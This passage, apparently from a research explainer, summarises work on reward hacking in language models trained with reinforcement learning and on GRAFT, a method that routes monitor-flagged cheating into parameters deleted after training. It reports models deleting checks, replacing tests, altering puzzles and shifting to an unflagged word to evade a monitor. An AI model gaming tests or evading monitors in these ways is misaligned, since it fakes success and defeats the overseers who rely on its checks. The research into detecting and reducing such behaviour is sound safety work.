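The fifth premise predicts this result, but finding the new exploit did not require a worst-case search. Before reinforcement learning, the model already deleted the check in 1.6 percent of attempts and changed the puzzle in 0.8 percent. The researchers had fine-tuned it on data chosen to make such cheating more common. Training then shifted the model toward deleting the check, the more common of the two remaining exploits. The researchers also chose tasks in which a penalty would fail in this way, so the experiment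 does not show how often penalties fail like this in practice.

Their alternative, GRAFT, lets the model cheat during training and removes the cheating afterward. It adds two sets of new parameters to the model, one to keep and one that the developer deletes after training. Attempts that the monitor flags change only the second set, while all other attempts change both. The monitor never affects the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for evading it.

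Before the deletion, the model replaced the test in up to 38 percent of attempts. Afterward, cheating of every kind was close to zero, and on a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning. When the researchers instead let every attempt change both sets, the model still cheated in about 22 percent of attempts after the deletion.

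Ward and colleagues suggest that the undetected kinds of cheating never spread because a model that already earns full reward by replacing the test gains little from finding another way to cheat. Lyu and colleagues found that exploits of learned judges compete in the same way. Penalizing the easiest exploit creates an incentive to find the next one, which GRAFT avoids by leaving the easiest exploit available.

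This cannot be the whole explanation, because GRAFT also reduced undetected cheating in some simpler tasks where the model kept doing it throughout training. In one, a model with 135 million parameters answered questions such as what color a banana is, and earned a bonus for words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor caught all of these words except "indeed". When trained with a penalty, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently. With GRAFT, discarding the parameters removed most of the habit, perhaps because they had come to represent the use of such words in general.

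GRAFT frequently did worse on the intended task than a penalty did, possibly because the model stored some useful skills in the parameters that the developer deletes. If the model cheats in every attempt, it never produces an honest solution for training to reinforce, so Ward and colleagues also train the part they keep on separate tasks where cheating is impossible or penalized. Leaving out this extra training made no significant difference on the puzzles, but it reduced performance to almost nothing in two of the six simpler tasks.

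A version of the method was tried on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which was trained to imitate recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the resulting model never did, while a model trained only on honest attempts cheated on about 30 percent. Without that instruction, most methods led to little cheating, and the comparison was inconclusive. Because the model imitated fixed examples instead of being trained with reinforcement learning, it had no opportunity to search for new exploits.

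Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that their experiments used small models and simple monitors. None of the reinforcement learning experiments used a language model as the monitor, and such a monitor might miss cheating in less predictable ways. GRAFT also depends on the detected cheating having enough in common with the undetected cheating. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to replace the monitor with a "hacking" direction inside the model, computed from 20 pairs of cheating and honest solutions. Even the most informative version of that direction did not reliably separate the two.
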